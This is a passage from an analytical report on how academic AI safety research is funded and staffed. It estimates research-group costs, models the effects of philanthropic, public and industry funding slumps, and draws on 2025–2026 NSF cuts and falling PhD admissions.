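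The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The classifier gives each paper a single topic, so some control papers may be under monitoring (53) or scalable oversight (164), and some papers on model organisms may be under scheming and deception (34). Researchers also publish much of this work as preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, which is why Arb Research included blog posts in its 2025 survey of technical safety. The dedicated organisations don't publish many control papers at the conferences either, so the gap may reflect where people publish more than what professors study.

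The growth of interpretability research suggests that academics can take up topics that others lead. In the discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one commenter proposed that the dedicated safety field should define problems clearly and leave academics to solve them. Another doubted this, because much of the progress in understanding models' internal mechanisms had come from Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. The first commenter replied that SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining models, came from universities. At the conferences, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Some of those interpretability papers are from companies, but a topic that companies led is now clearly part of mainstream machine learning. The same could happen with control in a few years.

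Quality is harder to judge. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers. Its maker started with about 350 papers and had Claude pick out the safety papers among those that cited at least three of them. He concluded that most were not substantive and that academics had written them mainly to build careers. He was new to the field, relied on a model's summaries and didn't compare university papers with company ones, so this is only an impression, though a common one. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought that there was "probably some prejudice" in the AI safety community against traditional academia.

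If Vojta is right that much of the discount comes from researchers' motives, changing those motives could achieve more than creating faculty positions. In the invented example, reducing the discount from 97 to 80 percent would make existing academics about seven times as useful.

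## Could the professors keep the field going through a funding slump?

Money for AI was plentiful in 2026, so a funding slump is hypothetical. Wisconsin and Binghamton had large gifts to spend, companies were outbidding universities for professors, and demand for AI chips was so high that suppliers were running out. Nvidia's finance chief told investors in November 2025 that "the clouds are sold out", according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*.

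If funding fell for several years, most tenured safety professors would keep their jobs, but their groups would shrink. The professors could probably keep the field going in universities, but they couldn't replace the non-profits and companies, which now do most of the work.

### Three kinds of slump

AI safety gets its money from philanthropy, governments and AI companies, and any of these could fall while the others held up.

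Philanthropic funding can fall quickly because the field has few large donors. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, so did a charitable fund that had promised money to many AI safety projects. Non-profits would suffer most from a similar loss. Of the field's roughly 604 full-time-equivalent technical staff, about 340 work at non-profits, start-ups and small independent groups. Universities have 126, the four largest AI companies about 90 and the British government's AI Security Institute 50. Professors look less dependent on philanthropy, since only about 5 percent of safety papers credit Open Philanthropy, but those who mainly study safety probably depend on it more than that figure suggests.

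Public research budgets matter more to the average professor. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main public funder of academic computing research in the United States. A cut to its budget would hurt safety professors along with everyone else in their departments. It would also hurt their universities, because federal grants include money for buildings and administration.

AI companies could also contract, for example if investors stopped expecting the models to earn back their cost. Companies might then lay off safety researchers, some of whom still hold professorships. Few professors depend on company money, so this slump would affect them mainly through the job market.

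### What one group costs

An invented group illustrates what a slump would do to a professor. It has one associate professor, five PhD students, one postdoc and a modest computing budget. Most of the costs below come from the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), which publishes the amounts its engineers should put in grant applications. UAB's *FY27 Proposal Budget Resources* (2026) lists $50,588 a year for a PhD student, covering a $30,000 stipend, tuition and health insurance. A postdoc costs $71,233 with benefits.

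The median associate professor of computing earns $149,014 for nine months, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*. Adding benefits at 26.3 percent, UAB's rate for postdocs, brings that to about $188,000. Grants can add summer pay, but Florida State University's *Facts Sheet* says NSF normally covers no more than two months of a professor's salary in a year. The $50,000 figure for computing is a guess.

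| Item | Yearly cost | Who normally pays |
|---|---|---|
| Professor, nine months | $188,000 | University |
| Professor, two summer months | $42,000 | Grants |
| Five PhD students | $253,000 | Grants |
| One postdoc | $71,000 | Grants |
| Computing | $50,000 | Grants |
| Total | $604,000 | Grants pay $416,000 |

The table leaves out the payment for buildings and administration, so the professor would have to win well over $416,000 a year.

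UAB is also cheap. Georgia Tech's *Planning Proposal Budgets* tells scientists to budget a $37,500 stipend per research assistant in 2026–27, rising to $45,500 five years later. MIT paid its doctoral research assistants $51,226 in 2025–26. The University of California's *Graduate Student Researcher* pay scale runs from $3,174 to $4,480 a month for half-time work from October 2026, and wages are only part of the cost. The university's *ASE Compensation Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the cost of an out-of-state Irvine student with dependents at $102,943 a year, including tuition, insurance and child care. Without the family insurance and child care, the cost is about $91,000, and five students at that price would raise the group's need for grants from $416,000 to about $617,000. Berkeley, which has four of the posts in the strict count, uses the same pay scale.

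Even the cheap version of the group is expensive by the profession's standards. CRA reports that the median American department with 26 to 50 tenure-track professors spent $10.84 million of outside money on research in 2025, or about $285,000 per professor in a department of 38.

### What survives when grants fall

Students who lose their grant money can sometimes teach instead. They needn't lose pay, since MIT gives teaching assistants slightly more than research assistants, but teaching takes about half their working time. Suppose the department can find teaching posts for two of the five.

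If grants fall by half, the professor has $208,000. Three students on grants cost $152,000 and computing costs $50,000, which leaves about $6,000, too little to keep the postdoc or cover the professor's summer pay. If grants vanish, only the professor's nine-month salary and the two students paid for teaching remain.

| | Normal | Grants halved | Grants gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's nine-month salary | paid | paid | paid |
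| Professor's summer pay | two months | none | none |
| PhD students | 5 | 5, two of them teaching | 2, both teaching |
| Postdocs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing | $50,000 | $50,000 | none |
| Research, in FTEs | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The last row counts the professor and each teaching student as half an FTE. If a group loses half its grants, its research falls by about a third, and if it loses the rest, most of the remaining research goes too. Fifty such groups would shrink from 325 FTEs to 225 and then to 75, and those 75 would equal about an eighth of the technical field today.

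It may be too pessimistic to assume that only two of the professor's five students would get teaching posts. In CRA's data the average department supports 173 doctoral students, and universities already pay for two-thirds of them through teaching, fellowships and research posts. At that rate the professor would keep three students. But grants pay for about 58 students in the average department, and after a general cut they would all need other support at once. The department already has 78 teaching assistants and can't easily double that number.

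There are also fewer courses to teach. CRA found that master's enrolment fell by a quarter in 2025 at the 122 departments that reported it in both 2024 and 2025, and master's students often pay full tuition. Private universities have more room to support students, since they pay for 53 percent of their research assistants, compared with 35 percent at public ones. If safety grants were the only ones to disappear, the professor's students would compete with far fewer people for teaching posts, and perhaps four of the five could stay.

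### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

American universities have been through a mild version of the public slump since 2025. The White House asked for a 57 percent cut to NSF's budget, but Congress rejected the cut in January 2026 and gave the agency $8.75 billion. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) calculates that this is almost exactly what NSF had in 2006 after inflation, and about 14 percent less than at its peak in 2020. He has spent much of his career arguing for the agency, but his totals come from public records.

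The money became less dependable, however. NSF lost about a third of its staff, the White House fired its entire governing board in April 2026, and a 43-day government shutdown delayed new grants. In April NSF also put a hold on new awards to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale, according to *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026). Proposals from these universities and their collaborators had waited an average of 91 days in an office that usually takes ten. The four universities had received 13 new grants in about eight months of that fiscal year, compared with 218 in all of 2024. Researchers could still spend the grants they already had, and NSF lifted the hold for three of the four universities at the end of May.

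Hardly any of the best-known safety professors were at the universities hit hardest by the grant freezes. Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* describes how the administration froze more than $2 billion of Harvard's grants, and how Columbia paid a $200 million fine to get $400 million back. Brown, Cornell and Northwestern also made deals, and a judge restored hundreds of grants at the University of California, Los Angeles. None of these six employs any of the core nineteen. Princeton is the only university on NSF's hold list that does (Fisac). The direct damage to the field was therefore probably small, but only by luck.

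PhD admissions fell much more widely. Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reports an NSF survey of science, engineering and health programmes in which the number of new full-time graduate students fell by about 10 percent from 2024 to 2025. Total enrolment fell from 818,100 to 796,300, entirely because there were fewer master's students. Computing did worse at the doctoral level. According to CRA, 119 departments admitted 2,982 new doctoral students in 2025, down 12.8 percent from 3,419 the year before.

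Ph.D. admissions fell again in 2026, by 15 percent at 55 leading research universities, according to *U of A reports 1% increase in Ph.D. admissions amid nationwide decline*. If computing departments followed that average, their 2026 intake would be about a quarter below 2024. A professor who used to take one new student a year would then take none in about one year out of four.

Changes in graduate admissions varied widely between universities. World Journal's *美研究型大學錄取博士生減少 科學界出現警訊*, a Chinese-language summary of New York Times reporting, says MIT expected about 500 fewer new graduate students, a drop of nearly 20 percent. Caltech cut its intake by 40 percent, and the University of Washington's astronomy department took no new doctoral students. The University of Arizona expected its admissions to rise by 1 percent because it had decided to protect them.

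Caltech's graduate dean blamed uncertainty about funding, not budget cuts. A PhD takes five to six years, so a department that can't predict its grants may not want to commit to a new student. The Association of American Universities reports that some universities now let departments admit only students whose support they can guarantee. Others have paused doctoral admissions, including in AI.

Computing departments cut their doctoral intake in a year when their outside research money was rising, which is good evidence for the dean's explanation. Median externally funded spending at the 57 American departments CRA tracked rose from $8.6 million in 2024 to $10.0 million in 2025, the biggest rise in five years. Most of the gain went to departments that were already rich. The 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending in the bottom quarter barely changed. Spending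 lags behind new grants, so the figures may yet fall, and visa problems probably kept some foreign students away. Still, in a future slump, a department may stop admitting students well before it runs out of money.

University money shrank at the same time. An MIT vice chancellor wrote in a letter in the student newspaper, The Tech (2026), that the tax on the university's investment income had just risen from 1.4 to 8 percent and that research charged to federal grants had fallen by 16 percent. The vice chancellor argued that MIT couldn't simply spend its endowment instead, because state law requires it to preserve the fund's purchasing power. MIT's *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy FAQ* (2026) shows a small effect on research groups, with the central money that helps pay research assistants' tuition 4 percent lower in the 2026 fiscal year.

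No one seems to have published figures for AI safety groups alone. These groups may have done better than the average computing group because philanthropies were still paying for safety work. They would do worse if Congress accepted the White House's 2027 budget request, which Widder says would cut the success rate of NSF applications from 19 to 7 percent. A professor would then need about 14 applications to win one grant, up from about five. The request would also close NSF's directorate for the social sciences, a likely source of money for AI governance scholars who run surveys. Congress rejected a similar request a year earlier, so the full cut is unlikely.

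### Keeping supervisors who know the subject

Professors could claim to keep the field going through a funding slump if they retained enough supervisors who know the subject, trained enough new researchers, and continued the research that needs large-scale computing.

Of all the things the field needs, professors have the best chance of preserving its supply of supervisors. Tenured professors keep their salaries without grants, and most governance professors can also keep working without grants. Ten years after a slump began, a tenured professor would still be there to teach a course, advise a student or explain to a new funder what people had tried before.

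If AI companies shrank, the number of supervisors might even grow. Bowman, Dragan and Song still appear to hold university posts they could return to. Most AI researchers who moved to industry before 2021 stayed there, but company pay was rising then. Someone whose team had just closed would have a much stronger reason to return. But most safety researchers at companies have no university post to go back to, and universities would be hiring slowly if their endowments had fallen with the stock market.

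The professors might not be able to keep the field going, partly because many in the strict count are assistant professors. An assistant professor who can't pay students will publish less and may not get tenure as a result.

Tenure protects the person in a post, but the university doesn't have to refill the post when that person leaves. In the departments CRA follows from year to year, the number of tenure-track assistant professors fell 6.6 percent in 2025, associate professors 1.1 percent and full professors 5.4 percent, though some of the assistant professors had been promoted. Nine in ten departments lost at least one faculty member. They expected to hire about 11.5 percent more assistant professors the next year, but universities can cancel such plans, as Harvard's freeze showed. If Russell retired during a slump, Berkeley might leave his post empty for years. The field has about 50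 people, three to seven of them already at companies, so a few such vacancies would matter.

The more serious problem is that professors can leave the subject without leaving their jobs. Eight of the core nineteen were established professors who switched to safety, and they could switch again within a year or so, even if they were still interested in safety. A professor with five students to pay has to apply for grants in subjects that have funding, and after two or three such grants the group works mainly on the new subject.

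In a letter titled *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026), the agency's acting head, promised fewer and more purposeful calls for proposals and listed "harnessing AI to accelerate discovery" among NSF's priorities. An interpretability researcher could easily move into that area by studying protein models instead of chatbots. Stone also promised money for basic research in each discipline, so professors who want to stay in safety would still have somewhere to apply.

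Any estimate of how many professors would leave safety research in a slump is a guess. None of the core nineteen seems to have left so far, but budgets have grown during most of their time in the field. If half of the eight who switched to safety switched back, the group would lose about a fifth of its members. The same proportional loss would reduce the strict count from 50 to about 40, or roughly 35 supervisors after excluding those at companies.

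A slump would hurt some topics more than others. Robustness and interpretability are useful to people who build ordinary products, so professors could continue much of that work under another heading, such as reliable machine learning, which is how several of them started. Research on models that deceive their developers has fewer potential funders outside the safety field, so it would be harder to pay for once the safety money ran out.

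### Training enough new researchers

The number of new PhDs a year equals the number of professors times the students each one has, divided by the length of a PhD in years. Fifty professors with five students each produce about 45 new PhDs a year if students take five and a half years to graduate.

The table compares that with the 604 technical FTEs. The range in the third column is based on the strict count of 35 to 70 professors.

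| Students per professor | New PhDs a year (50 professors) | Range | Share of today's technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (normal) | 45 | 32–64 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 27 | 19–38 | 4.5% |
| 2 (grants gone) | 18 | 13–25 | 3% |

Whether 45 is enough depends on how long people stay. If the average researcher spends ten years in the field, about 60 people leave each year. If the average is 20 years, about 30 leave. It also depends on how many new PhDs take safety jobs. If only half do, the professors supply about 23 a year in normal times, which in either case is too few to keep the field at its present size, let alone grow it by 20 percent a year. Other routes, such as the MATS fellowship, people who switch from ordinary machine learning and graduates who go straight to a company, make up the difference.

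If each of the 190 professors who are in the broad count but not the strict one had one student at a time on a safety topic, they would add about 35 PhDs a year. But they are also the most likely to stop offering such topics when the grants end, since safety was never their main subject.

A slump would take years to reduce the number of graduates. Students admitted in 2025 will mostly finish in 2030 or 2031, even if admissions fall in the meantime. This delay is already visible in computing, where departments awarded 14 percent more doctorates in 2025 than the year before while admitting 13 percent fewer new students, according to CRA. CRA expects the smaller intake to reduce the number of graduates in the early 2030s and then the supply of postdocs and new professors.

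That delay would help in a slump of two or three years. Existing students would keep working if their departments found ways to pay them, and they might graduate just as funders returned. A slump of six years or more would be much worse, because the field would have few graduates to hire when it tried to grow again. It would also have fewer candidates for permanent posts, so lost supervisors would be harder to replace.

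The 604 figure is also an undercount. If the technical field actually has closer to 850 FTEs, 45 new PhDs would be about 5 percent of it.

### Research that needs large computing

Professors can't keep this research going through a slump because they do very little of it now. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour for one advanced AI chip, the hypothetical group's $50,000 would pay for about 20,000 hours, enough to run two chips all year. Companies train their best models on tens of thousands of chips.

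Public money won't close that gap. Ellen Zegura, then acting head of computing research at NSF, said at a public meeting in January 2026 that NSF "will be priced out of" some of the most powerful systems, FedScoop reported. The agency hopes to give many researchers access to systems one level down. Zegura thought academics had to be within "shooting distance" of the top systems, because otherwise nobody could take an idea from a small test to a large one.

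A lot of safety research fits that lower level. Researchers can download open models and study what happens inside them, look for attacks that break them, or train small models to misbehave and try to detect it. Models that companies have already released would stay available through a slump. Universities would have to leave out work on the newest and largest models, such as checking whether a training method still works at a hundred times the scale.

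How much this matters depends on who else is still paying. If donors or governments cut back while the companies prospered, company safety teams could carry on with the large experiments, though outsiders would find it harder to check their work. If the companies contracted, only government institutes, if anyone, would be left to do that research. But unsold chips would get cheaper and the biggest models would grow more slowly, so professors might come within Zegura's shooting distance without any new money.

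### Each test under each slump

The table assumes a slump of about five years, in which only one source of money falls at a time.

| | Philanthropy falls | Public budgets fall | AI companies contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep supervisors | Yes, though some change subject | Mostly, with losses among assistant professors | Yes, and a few return |
| Train enough researchers | No, though most groups keep their students | No, and the shortage lasts into the next decade | No, but the field needs fewer |
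| Keep up research with large computing | No, but companies continue | No, but companies continue | No, though computing gets cheaper |

A fall in philanthropy would hurt non-profits far more than professors, who could turn to the NSF or to teaching. But it would also shrink fellowships like MATS, so the field would need more from universities just as the universities lost some of their own grants. Professors who wanted to keep working on safety would probably each keep a group of three to five students, roughly as in the "grants halved" column.

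A fall in public budgets is the worst case for professors because it reduces grants, university income and admissions at the same time. The losses of 2025 and 2026 came without any large cut to NSF's budget, so a large cut would probably do much more damage. Philanthropy could make up some of the loss. At UAB's price of $50,588 a year per student, supporting all 250 PhD students of 50 professors would cost $12.6 million a year, and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical research had about three times that amount available.

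If the companies cut back, that would be the mildest case for universities and perhaps the hardest for the field's research. With fewer jobs in industry, more graduates would apply for PhDs and postdocs, so professors would find it easier to recruit. But fewer companies would be left to hire their students afterwards.

All three could easily happen together. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from a co-founder of Facebook, so a crash in technology shares would probably reduce its giving just as the companies laid people off. University endowments also own technology shares, and a government short of tax revenue might cut research funding. The 50 professors would then be close to the "grants gone" column, each with a salary and two students supported by teaching, and together they would do perhaps 75 FTEs of research.
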